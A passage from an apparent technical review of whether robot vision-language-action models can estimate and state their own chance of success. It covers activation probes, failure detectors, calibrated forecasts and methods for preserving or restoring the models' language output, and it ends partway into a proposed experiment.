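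Dalal and colleagues repeated their direction training with unrelated words, such as "purple" in place of "forward" and "seven" in place of "backward". The model still had to distinguish the same six movements, but the labels no longer described them. The robot's success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 63.3%, compared with 71.9% with the right words and 61.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. The meaning of the words evidently mattered in training, and the same kind of substitution could show whether it also matters in the model's answers.

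A model that can hold a conversation may still give poor probabilities to words about its robot's task, so the gap between "Yes" and "No" may not be meaningful when the model is shown an image from the robot's camera. Lian and colleagues measured how well two fine-tuned models predicted the instruction from an image in the Goal suite. The average loss was 8.51 nats per token for the baseline and 9.47 for *LangForce*, or typical probabilities of about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 13,000 for the correct token. They interpret the higher loss as healthy uncertainty about which task to do. But the suite has only ten tasks, and a predictor that gave the ten instructions equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the entire instruction. Most of the measured loss must therefore come from something else, perhaps the prompt format or damage to the language output.

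### Asking a VLA about its next movement

None of these experiments involved asking a fine-tuned policy how likely it was to succeed. In the closest test, Dalal and colleagues asked VLAs which way the robot's hand should move next and compared their answers with the actions they output for the same images.

The question offered six options: left, right, up, down, forward and backward. To make the correct answer clear, the researchers used only moments when the robot was moving noticeably and kept the same main direction for the next five frames. They also converted the answers from the camera's point of view to the robot's coordinates.

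| Model | Robot success | Answer matched action | Correlation of matching with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 16.8% | −0.03 |
| Co-trained on image questions | 48.5% | 14.3% | +0.10 |
| MolmoAct, another co-trained VLA | 53.5% | 13.2% | −0.18 |
| Anchoring and direction words | 71.9% | 78.4% | +0.51 |

Random answers would match one time in six, or 16.7%. The ordinary policy completed most of its tasks, so it was usually moving in a sensible direction, but its answers were no better than chance. A probe could read the direction from the backbone's activations with 86% accuracy on familiar tasks, so the information was there but didn't reach the answer. Co-training on general image questions didn't help, perhaps because those questions were never about the movement in the same image that the policy was acting on.

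The model in the last row had learned to name directions during training. The skill carried over to a test question with different wording, but the result provides little evidence about whether a VLA could describe its behaviour without such training. The correlation of 0.51 means that this model succeeded more often in attempts where its answers matched its movements. Dalal and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that agreement causes success. In the other three models, agreement barely predicted success.

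A question about success would be harder than one about direction. The right direction is often visible in the image, and the policy is already computing its movement, but success also depends on everything that happens afterwards. If an ordinarily fine-tuned VLA can't state which way it is about to move, there is little reason to trust its "Yes" when the question is whether it will finish the task.

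## What the fine-tuned policy still encodes about success

Dalal and colleagues could read a VLA's next direction of movement from its activations, although the model's own answers about it were no better than chance. Information about success might survive fine-tuning in the same way. If it does, the policy lacks only a way to put that information into words. Otherwise, repairing the language output would produce fluent but uninformative statements about success.

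### How a probe works

To fit a linear probe, researchers run the frozen policy, save the activations h at one layer, and look for weights w and a constant b such that

v̂ = w · h + b

comes close to some quantity v that they already have, such as the outcome of the attempt. They then score the probe on attempts they didn't use for fitting, often with

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average of v. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a constant guess at the average has 0, and a probe that does worse than the constant guess has a negative R².

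Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't do much computation of its own, but a simple probe can miss information. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used language models' activations from before they had written anything to predict whether they would answer correctly. For one model set to reason at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small nonlinear network reached 0.76.

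A good score also doesn't reveal what the probe relies on, which may be nothing more than which task the robot is doing.

### Predicting success from frozen features

The broadest test comes from Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*. They used 1,400 successful and failed attempts at the LIBERO-Goal tasks, about 312,000 frames in all. Every frame of a failed attempt got a target of 0. In a successful attempt of length T, the target at step t was

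v(t) = 0.99^(T − 1 − t),

which is 1 at the last step, 0.61 fifty steps earlier and 0.22 a hundred and fifty steps earlier. This target combines whether the robot succeeds with how soon, so it isn't the probability of success, q. A state from which success is certain but 150 steps away should get 0.22.

Probes were fitted to the features of several VLAs and of models that have never controlled a robot, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. An untrained random projection served as a baseline.

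| Source of features | R² on familiar tasks | R² on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's joint and gripper readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

To test whether the probes relied only on task identity or elapsed time, Zhang and colleagues paired frames from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.2. Probes on π0.5 ordered about 92% of these pairs correctly, averaged over ten runs, which task and time can't explain. Accuracy fell to 50% with shuffled labels, but this adds little, because any method of scoring the frames would get about 50% when the right answers are swapped at random.

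Two frames from the same step can still look very different, since the plate may be most of the way to its target in one while the gripper may have missed it in the other. A person could also order them from the images. Zhang and colleagues report this control only for π0.5, so it doesn't show whether DINOv2 would have done as well.

A probe also helped choose actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 candidate movements. The software tried the first five actions of each candidate in the simulator, applied the probe to the resulting observation, and rewound the simulator. If any candidates completed the task, the software chose the one of those with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it chose the candidate with the highest sum of probe score and simulator reward.

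| Task | Usual policy | Random candidate | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine bottle on rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The gains on the first two tasks are unlikely to be due to chance, but the probe may not account for all of them. The selector also used the simulator's reward and information about which candidates had succeeded, and the comparison doesn't include a selector with only those two signals. Guided selection took more than 20 times as long as the usual policy, and a real robot can't return the world to its earlier state after trying 16 movements.

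A search method by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues better isolates the learned success estimate. It simulated the outcome of each candidate action, but chose among the outcomes using only a trained success predictor. With this search, OpenVLA's success rate on three new tasks rose by 13 percentage points to 55%. The predictor took action-token probabilities as its input, so the result doesn't show what the policy's hidden activations would add.

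### A view of the scene or knowledge of the policy

DINOv2 comes within 0.07 of OpenVLA on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new ones. It has no policy and receives no instruction, so its probe can only use what is visible in the image. Even the random projection achieves most of this performance. The simplest explanation is that the probes mainly recognise scenes that tend to come shortly before success, such as a plate close to its target.

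The design couldn't have revealed much private knowledge. All the probes predicted the outcomes of the same 1,400 attempts, and the paper doesn't name the policy that made them. Probes on OpenVLA and π0.5 features did about equally well, although at most one of those models could have made all the attempts. A test of self-knowledge would need each policy to make its own attempts, as in the comparison of two checkpoints.

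The probe's response to instructions also counts against reading it as a forecast. π0.5's best features came from its vision encoder, which never receives the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe on a later layer, where image and instruction have mixed, by replacing the right instruction with one from another task. An estimate of success should be higher with the right instruction. The probe's score changed with the instruction, but it was higher for the right one in only 54% of pairs. The rate was 91% on the wine rack task and 16% on the middle drawer task. Two more sets of runs, with a different layer or random seed, gave overall rates of 37% and 45%.

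LIBERO may be too repetitive to distinguish the two kinds of knowledge. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) replaced the policy with a lookup table that, at each step, found the demonstration frames most similar to the current view and averaged the movements that followed them. This succeeded 88.7% of the time with features from a small standard image classifier and a search limited to demonstrations of the right task. If the current image is nearly enough to choose the next movement, it is probably also good evidence of how the attempt is going.

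On other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues' probes failed to generalize to new tasks. With π0.5 features on RobotWin, a set of two-armed tasks, R² reached 0.87 on familiar tasks but was between −0.78 and −0.93 on new ones, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

π0's low score is a puzzle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialising for action squeezed out information about outcomes. Grachev and colleagues found a similar collapse when they searched for similar frames using π0's backbone activations. The lookup table succeeded 86.9% of the time with the backbone from before LIBERO fine-tuning, and 17.9% with the one from after. Five of the other seven fine-tuned backbones improved, and two got slightly worse, so this isn't a general effect of action training.

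The fine-tuned π0 completed 71.9% of the tasks, so it must still encode some information about the scene. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for VLAs, used a small network to separate failures from successes based on π0's activations just before they become a movement, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. The information about success may therefore lie mainly in the action expert. If so, the language head couldn't use it for a self-report, because the action expert receives input from the backbone but sends nothing back.

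### What action training adds

A VLA and DINOv2 differ in many ways, and comparing them doesn't separate the effects of those differences. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between the VLA π0.5 and PaliGemma, the VLM it was built from.

They fine-tuned π0.5 on 5,000 demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, then fitted a linear probe using 300 successful demonstrations of six of them. The probe never saw a failure. Its target was the fraction of the attempt still to come,

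ζ(t) = 1 − t/T,

and the failure score was the gap between the probe's estimate and the usual schedule:

s(t) = ζ̂(t) − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. Suppose that is 200 steps. At step 100, half the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3 and the robot is running late.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built the same kind of probe on PaliGemma and on Robometer, a VLM trained on robot videos to judge progress. They tested all the probes on 600 attempts by the policy, half of which failed.

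| Source of activations | R² for time remaining | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Robometer, as released | 0.63 | 0.61 |

They conclude that learning to predict actions improves the representation of progress, and that merely seeing robots does not. The gap between π0.5 and PaliGemma is probably real, but its cause is less certain, because π0.5 had also seen thousands of demonstrations from the same simulator, many times more than the fine-tuned Robometer had. Training PaliGemma on the same images without the actions would isolate the effect of the actions.

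This is compatible with the results from LIBERO-Goal, because Zhang and colleagues compared VLAs with general image models rather than with the VLAs' own backbones, and predicted a different quantity. In both studies, features from a model that had never output an action achieved most of the predictive performance, and the policy's features did somewhat better. *FailPatch* (2026) found a similar gap when it used probes to distinguish moments before a failure from moments during and after it. The AUROC was 0.79 with vision features, 0.83 with the activations that produce actions, and only 0.69 with the movements themselves.

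The policy's extra information may come from its planned movement, which an image model doesn't have. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read the direction of movement from π0.5's action expert. The probes' confidence predicted failure better than the other signals they tried, and this result depended on training the probes with real directions instead of random labels.

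However, if an attempt runs long, the expected time remaining falls below zero, and the progress score s(t) rises even if the probe's output never changes. Failed attempts often run until the time limit, so elapsed time alone might detect many of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't include an elapsed-time baseline. The released Robometer has an AUROC of 0.61 with the same formula, which suggests that elapsed time doesn't fully explain the other scores, but it could explain part of them.

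The warnings also came late. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, the π0.5 probe had flagged none of the failures a quarter of the way through the attempt, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. On a real arm, its AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones averaged 0.78, but it was 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, a task with only 20 attempts where a few spilled beans change little in the image.

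### Signs of failure before and after it happens

*SAFE* shows why late warnings are common. Its plots of π0-FAST's activations contain a "failure zone", a region where failed attempts at different tasks end up. In the paper's example, the robot carries a pot normally, then drops it. The activations move into the zone only after the drop, so the move reflects the failure rather than predicting it.

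The detector in *SAFE* is a small network trained on whole attempts that researchers labelled as successes or failures. Its average AUROC over four combinations of model and simulator was about 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones, compared with at most 0.56 and 0.62 for simple scores based on action-token probability. But the labels mark every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, both before anything went wrong and after a mistake such as dropping a pot.

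In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that frames from after a failure teach a probe to recognize failed scenes rather than approaching failures. They marked when each failure began and trained the probe only on earlier frames. On new tasks, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. The activations therefore contain some advance warning of failure, but the usual probe training makes poor use of it.

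### Turning activations into probabilities

A progress score or a distance from a failure zone isn't a probability. *VLAConf* and the method of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues both produce one.

*VLAConf* starts by measuring how familiar a situation is. It gives each frame of the successful demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, and trains a small network to predict that list from the frozen VLA's activations, the robot's joint readings and the step number. The lists are random, so the network can only memorise them. If a situation occurs once, the network can reproduce its list exactly. If it occurs n times with n different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which most of the +1s and −1s cancel, and the average squared entry is about 1/n. A small output therefore indicates a familiar situation. The method averages these outputs over the attempt so far to get u, and fits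 two numbers to a set of labelled successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β − αu), with α ≥ 0.

During attempts by π0.5 on three LIBERO suites, this gave a Brier score of 0.068, compared with 0.094 for a constant forecast. Its AUROC for failures was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a logistic regression fitted directly to the activations. The constant forecast had a lower calibration error (0.017 compared with 0.062), but it can't rank attempts by their chance of success because it gives them all the same probability.

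The forecasts were much weaker before the robot moved. For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, the Brier score was 0.161 before the attempt, compared with 0.170 for always forecasting its success rate of 78.2%. Halfway through, the score was 0.107. Part of that improvement may come from the step number. If "halfway" means half of each attempt's own length, failed attempts reach it at a later step, so the step number partly reveals the outcome. Without the step number, the halfway score was 0.166, no better than the forecast before the attempt.

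On a real arm, *VLAConf* did no better than a constant forecast at each task's own success rate:

| Task | Successes | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant benefits from hindsight, and about 50 attempts per task is a small sample. Still, these results give no evidence that the method could distinguish good attempts from bad ones within a task.

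Francis-Meretzki and colleagues changed how the predictor learns. Ordinary training, as in *SAFE*, gives every moment of a failed attempt the label 0, even moments that looked just like those in successful attempts. Temporal-difference training instead fits each forecast to the next one, and only the last forecast to the outcome y:

loss = Σ_{t<T} (f(h_t) − f⁻(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − y)².

Here h_t is the predictor's input up to step t, and f⁻ is an older copy of the predictor, which keeps the training targets steady. When a robot drops a cup near the end of an attempt, the forecast just before the drop is trained toward a low target. Forecasts at the start are trained toward forecasts from the next few moments. Those moments look much the same in successful attempts, so the early forecasts stay near the average for such situations. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the forecast with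 the lowest expected Brier score at every step is the policy's value function, which is the policy's chance of success given everything observed so far.

They applied both kinds of training to the same network and the same activations as in *SAFE*, and tested on new tasks:

| Policy and robot | Brier, ordinary | Brier, temporal-difference | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
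| π0, simulated | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The Brier score improved in five of the six cases, but the ranking improved clearly in only two, so most of the benefit is better calibration. Half of the Franka attempts succeeded and half failed, so always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Ordinary training did worse than that, and temporal-difference training did only a little better.

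For OpenVLA in simulation, the network that received only action-token probabilities ranked attempts better than the one with access to hidden activations, and had a lower Brier score (0.197). These predictors also don't transfer well. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied the predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated attempts to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.41.

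### Why a decodable signal is not a self-report

In all these methods, people rather than the model turn activations into a forecast. They choose the layer, collect outcomes, fit the weights and often add a correction. The same procedure works on DINOv2, a vision model that has no policy and can't produce text.

A model's own answer takes a different route. As the formula for "Yes" and "No" showed, the answer depends on

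(w_Yes − w_No) · h,

where h is the final activation at the position of the answer. A probe computes w · h′ with its own weights, often at an earlier layer or on an average over many tokens. If the information about success lies at right angles to w_Yes − w_No, the probe's output can fall from 0.9 to 0.1 while the answer stays the same. It may also never reach the position where the answer begins.

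Even when a signal affects the output, it may not do so in the expected direction. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split activations into many separate features and named those that reliably accompanied a particular state or movement. One feature in π0.5 was active when the arm was about to move in a certain direction. Forcing it to a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while forcing random features gave 48%. A feature that predicts success could similarly lower the probability of "Yes".

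Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe reads. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) does this for probes that predict actions, by removing the probe's direction from the activations:

h_new = h − (h · u)u,

where u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. If behaviour changes more than it does after removing a random direction, the policy was using that information. The same operation would work for a question about success. If the answers stopped tracking outcomes once the direction was gone, they had depended on it. If nothing changed, the model might not use the information, or might hold a second copy elsewhere.

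Ahmed and colleagues also produced short written reports, but a separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote them from the monitor's list of which named features had been active and when. For example, a note might read that the policy decided to close the gripper but never represented a grasp. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about things like the grasp and the motion agreed with the list. However, the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a fixed rule applied to the same list.

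## Keeping or restoring the ability to answer in words

A probe gives an operator an estimated chance of success without using the model's language output. For a VLA to state the estimate itself, it must keep its ability to answer in words through action fine-tuning or regain it afterwards. Researchers have tried changing the training signal that reaches the backbone, changing the form of the robot data, limiting how far the weights can move, and editing the weights after training. Most of them wanted robots to handle new objects and instructions better, so their tests often measure the robot's behaviour rather than the model's answers.

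### Blocking the action expert's gradient

An action expert starts with random weights. In a model like π0, its early errors also change the backbone, disturbing weights learned from web-scale training. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this, which π0.7 later used too. The backbone's activations are treated as fixed numbers when weight updates are calculated from the expert's errors, so those errors change only the expert.

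The backbone then needs another way to learn about movement. Driess and colleagues train it to predict the same demonstrated actions as FAST tokens, along with image captions, answers to questions about images, and the positions of objects. The combined loss is

L = −Σ ln p(next text or action token) + ‖v_target − v_expert‖²,

where v is the velocity in flow matching. The first term trains the backbone and the second trains only the expert. The software needs the action tokens only during training.

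This didn't harm control. The insulated model succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on LIBERO's Spatial suite and 85.8% on the Long suite, compared with 96.8% and 85.2% for π0. On a real table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Training both outputs adds about 20% to the computation, but the model learns fast enough that training takes less computation overall. Freezing the backbone would have preserved its language ability completely, but a policy trained that way scored 0% at folding shirts.

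Driess and colleagues tested whether the robot went for the object named in the instruction, but didn't test written answers. Models trained with the gradient blocked did better than π0, though models without the block could also follow instructions well when the training mix included image-language data. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls this the clearest controlled result on whether web knowledge survives action training, and describes the evidence on that question as thin. The evidence on self-reports is thinner still, because a robot that follows instructions may still be unable to write an answer.

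The block alone probably wouldn't preserve written answers, because the backbone still trains on action tokens, which compete with words in the language head. Training on captions and image questions has to counteract this, and how well it does so seems to depend on the recipe. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a VLA that trained on robot and image-language data together and scored only slightly below its original VLM on most general language benchmarks, whereas the equal mix that Yu and colleagues tried failed. Xiaomi's mix included image-language data made from robot recordings, so the model trained on text about the same kind of scene in which it acted. But the model was tested straight after this joint training, so the results don't show whether it would still answer well after fine-tuning on one narrow task, the stage at which Guo and colleagues saw π0.5's answers become unreadable.

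### Writing actions as ordinary language

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, changed the robot data instead, reasoning that fine-tuning does less damage if the data resemble the text the model was originally trained on. In their method, VLM2VLA, Google's Gemini splits each recorded demonstration into steps. Each step gets a short name such as "Grasp Lid Handle", a description of the main directions of movement, and a list of displacements in ordinary decimal numbers. The VLA learns to output all three in turn, and software passes the numbers to the robot.

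They trained Gemma 3, an open VLM with 12 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. (A fixed scaling factor is left out here.) For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, that means training 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The table shows four of the twelve image-question benchmarks. MMMU has exam questions, and the other three cover text in photographs (TextVQA), charts (ChartQA) and everyday scenes (RealWorldQA).

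| Model | MMMU | TextVQA | ChartQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | 46.0 | 68.9 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| VLM2VLA | 42.7 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 43.3 |
| Same training, digits replaced by unused tokens | 45.9 | 64.2 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

For the third row, Hancock and colleagues kept the small updates but replaced the digits in the robot data with ten tokens that Gemma almost never uses. The model still kept most of its language ability, so the small updates account for most of that retention. Using ordinary numbers mattered more for control than for keeping language ability. When the instruction was to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with rarely used tokens in 30%.

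VLM2VLA needs no web data during fine-tuning. Labelling the demonstrations with Gemini cost about $900, and training took roughly 300 GPU hours. The model's main drawback is that it is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each short sequence of movements. It also can't rotate the gripper. OpenVLA, which was trained on far more robot data, did better on the two simplest tasks but worse on instructions in other languages and on the cartoon task.

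This method also came closest to testing self-assessment. The training data included pairs of images with the name of a subtask, and the model had to judge whether the robot had completed the subtask between them. Hancock and colleagues found the model "unable to reliably perform this step" and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead. They give no accuracy figure. The model had trained on this question and had kept at least 85% of its original score on nearly every image-question benchmark, but it could not reliably recognise success after the fact, which is generally easier than forecasting it.

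### Limiting how far the weights move

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, keep the usual robot data and loss but hold some weights close to their original values. After certain training steps, the software moves a module's new weights θ̃ part of the way back towards the original weights θ₀:

θ = θ̃ − λ_k · r · (θ̃ − θ₀).

Here r is the share of the current distance from θ₀ that the latest step added. With λ_k = 1, the correction cancels that increase, and with λ_k = 0 it does nothing. The strength falls steadily from the first of the L modules to the last:

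λ_k = λ_max · (1 − (k − 1) / (L − 1)).

The pull is strongest on the vision encoder, which comes first, and absent from the language layers, which come last. Huang and colleagues chose this order after testing the effect of freezing different parts of the backbone. Freezing the vision encoder usually helped the robot, while freezing all the language layers cut its success rate to nearly zero in one simulator.

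MAPS needs no extra data or parameters. On a real robot arm, it raised average success from 40% to 72.5% on familiar tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on altered ones, with ten trials per task. Results in simulation were more mixed, and one model's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 44.0% to 42.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested only manipulation. Their method may well preserve what the model can recognise in an image, but it gives the least protection to the layers that feed the language head, so a model trained this way could still produce gibberish. The anchoring penalty that Dalal and colleagues used covers every layer, which makes it a better candidate for preserving the ability to answer in words.

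### Merging the original and fine-tuned weights

All of these methods have to be in place before or during training. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, repair a VLA that has already lost its language, using the original VLM as the source of what is missing. For every weight matrix that the two models share, the procedure is:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which gives the total change Δ = W_VLA − W_VLM.
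2. Split that change into simple components by singular value decomposition, Δ = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Each product uₖvₖᵀ is one pattern of change across the matrix, and σₖ is its size. The components run from largest to smallest.
3. Give each component a coefficient αₖ between 0 and 1, and build the merged matrix W_merged = W_VLM + Σₖ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ.
4. Learn the coefficients by gradient descent while both sets of weights stay frozen.

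Setting every αₖ to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting every αₖ to 1 gives the VLA. With different coefficients, the merged model can drop one pattern of change and keep another in the same matrix. Suppose fine-tuning made a change of size 5 that damaged language and a change of size 1 that the robot needs. A coefficient of 0 for the first and 1 for the second would remove the damage and keep the needed change. Blending the two matrices with a single coefficient could not do this. Parts that exist only in the VLA, such as the action expert, stay unchanged.

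The merged model's coefficients, about 380,000 in total, are trained on 5,000 LIBERO observations, each paired with the action the VLA would take and a caption written by PaliGemma, the original VLM. Two of the four loss terms train the model to reproduce PaliGemma's captions and word probabilities, and the other two train it to reproduce the VLA's actions. Training takes around three hours on one GPU.

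The next table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a general set of image questions, and on three kinds of questions about robot scenes (embodied questions). It also shows the success rate on three LIBERO suites. All figures are percentages.

| Model | VQAv2 | Object state | Spatial relations | Attributes | LIBERO Spatial | LIBERO Goal | LIBERO Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 44.4 | 21.7 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
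| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 15.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| π0-FAST, merged | 28.9 | 29.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| π0.5, merged | 48.7 | 32.3 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 |

For π0.5, merging recovered almost 90% of the lost VQAv2 accuracy and lowered average LIBERO success by about one percentage point. For π0-FAST, it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy and lowered success by almost nine points. Aissi and colleagues suggest that π0-FAST is harder to repair because its words and actions share an output layer. Success fell more on three kitchen tasks from another simulator, RoboCasa, where the average dropped from 51% to 45% for π0.5 and from 78% to 65% for π0-FAST.

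Simpler merging methods failed. When Aissi and colleagues blended π0-FAST with PaliGemma in fixed proportions, blends with 70% or less π0-FAST failed every LIBERO attempt. Even with one learned coefficient per layer, the merged π0.5 succeeded in only 3% to 6% of attempts.

In the merged π0.5, the coefficients of the 200 largest components averaged exactly zero. The biggest changes fine-tuning made to the weights were therefore unnecessary for control, at least on these tasks. This suggests that much of the language damage is avoidable. It doesn't show that the VLA still had the lost knowledge, because merging restores it from PaliGemma.

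The drop in performance was small for π0.5 but may be larger for other policies. The coefficients were fitted to images from LIBERO, which was also the setting of the main control test. The unmerged policies also performed worse here than in other work. π0-FAST succeeded 70% of the time on the Spatial suite, whereas Driess and colleagues reported 96.4%.

### Why π0.5 scores so poorly

π0.5 is a strange model to find near the bottom of a language test. Physical Intelligence trained it on captions, image questions and object detection as well as robot data, and Aissi and colleagues themselves describe it as co-trained. Yet it answered only 8.2% of the VQAv2 questions correctly, and its captions included strings such as "Wood Wood Wood".

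The checkpoint may be part of the explanation. Aissi and colleagues don't name theirs, but its success rate of 88% to 96% on LIBERO suggests that someone had fine-tuned it on LIBERO demonstrations. That fine-tuning probably included no text. Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the public code for the π models, supports only the flow-matching output of π0.5 for training and use. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the model card for another public version, adds that the parts for predicting subtasks and action tokens were never released. An outside developer who fine-tunes π0.5 with this code therefore doesn't train it to produce text.

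Narrow fine-tuning can't fully explain the poor answers, because the base checkpoint also did badly when Hancock and colleagues tested it. Their test suited the model poorly, since π0.5 expects views from several cameras and they supplied one image and masked the rest. The released code also has no standard way to ask the model a question. Aissi and colleagues don't report the wording of their prompts, and an unfamiliar format could also have lowered the scores they measured.

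Answer format seems to affect the scores, since a model can write sensible phrases and still fail a benchmark that requires one exact word or letter. MolmoAct, another co-trained VLA that Hancock and colleagues tested, scored 55.9 on questions about charts but 2.0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model must have been failing to give its answers in the required form. π0.5 scored 27.0 on AI2D and 24.0 on MMMU, roughly what guessing among four options would score. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, got coherent answers from the released π0.5 to a handful of questions.

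A developer's model card, *pi05 subtask*, describes training π0.5 for another 100 steps on subtask names and restricting its output to plain characters so that it would write the name of its next subtask. This is weak evidence that π0.5 can still produce language but needs some help to do so.

Co-training a model doesn't guarantee that its released weights can answer questions. Anyone who asks π0.5 for its chance of success should first check that it can answer simple questions about the same image in the same format. Reporting results separately for the base and fine-tuned checkpoints would also help.

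### Whose opinion comes back

The language half of the merging loss rewards agreement with PaliGemma, which has had no exposure to this policy's behavior. If PaliGemma would answer "80%" when asked how likely the robot is to open the drawer, the loss favors the same answer from the merged π0.5, whether the policy opens the drawer nine times in ten or never. That answer would suggest that the merged model understood the question, but not that its estimate is accurate.

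Merging PaliGemma with each of two checkpoints of one policy would move both merged models towards the same forecast, much as the unmodified backbone had to give the same forecast for both checkpoints. Restoring language this way can bring back the original model's assessment of the task without adding any information about the new policy.

Merging might accidentally let information about success affect the model's answers. The merged π0.5's weights are closer to the VLA's than to PaliGemma's in every layer, and probes can find such information in a VLA's activations. However, nothing in the training teaches the language head to use it, and the closest evidence is discouraging. The VLA that Dalal and colleagues co-trained on web questions named its own next direction of movement no better than chance.

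Knowledge insulation has a related weakness. The backbone learns what the demonstrators did, but the gradient block stops it from learning where the action expert makes mistakes. If the expert often closes the gripper too early on thin handles, that error never changes the backbone's weights. VLM2VLA has an advantage because it uses the same output for movements and answers. But its action training uses descriptions of the demonstrators' movements, not the results of its own attempts.

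None of the four main papers on these methods asked a model for its chance of success. Merging would make it fairly cheap to run the two-checkpoint comparison on VLAs that can answer:

1. Take an early and a late checkpoint, A and B, from one fine-tuning run, and merge each with the original VLM.
2. Choose 200 starting scenes in a simulator, and ask both merged models how likely the robot is to succeed from each. Record the stated probability and the relative probability of "Yes" and "No".
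3. Run each merged policy 20 times from every scene, 8,000 episodes in all. The unmerged policies won't do, because merging changes the success rate.
4. Ask the original VLM the same questions, and fit a probe to each merged model's activations using other scenes.

Write c_A(s) and c_B(s) for the two forecasts in scene s, and q_A(s) and q_B(s) for the success rates. The most informative number is the correlation across scenes between

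c_A(s) − c_B(s) and q_A(s) − q_B(s).

Subtracting removes factors that make a scene equally hard for both policies, such as an object at the edge of the arm's reach. If the forecasts depend only on the scene, the correlation should be near zero. The averages of c_A − c_B and q_A − q_B should be compared separately, to see whether the forecasts are higher for the policy that is better overall.

A success rate measured over twenty runs has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to 16. The test therefore needs scenes where the policies' success rates clearly differ. The experimenters should pick those scenes using separate runs, because otherwise some of the difference they select for will be due to chance.

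| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
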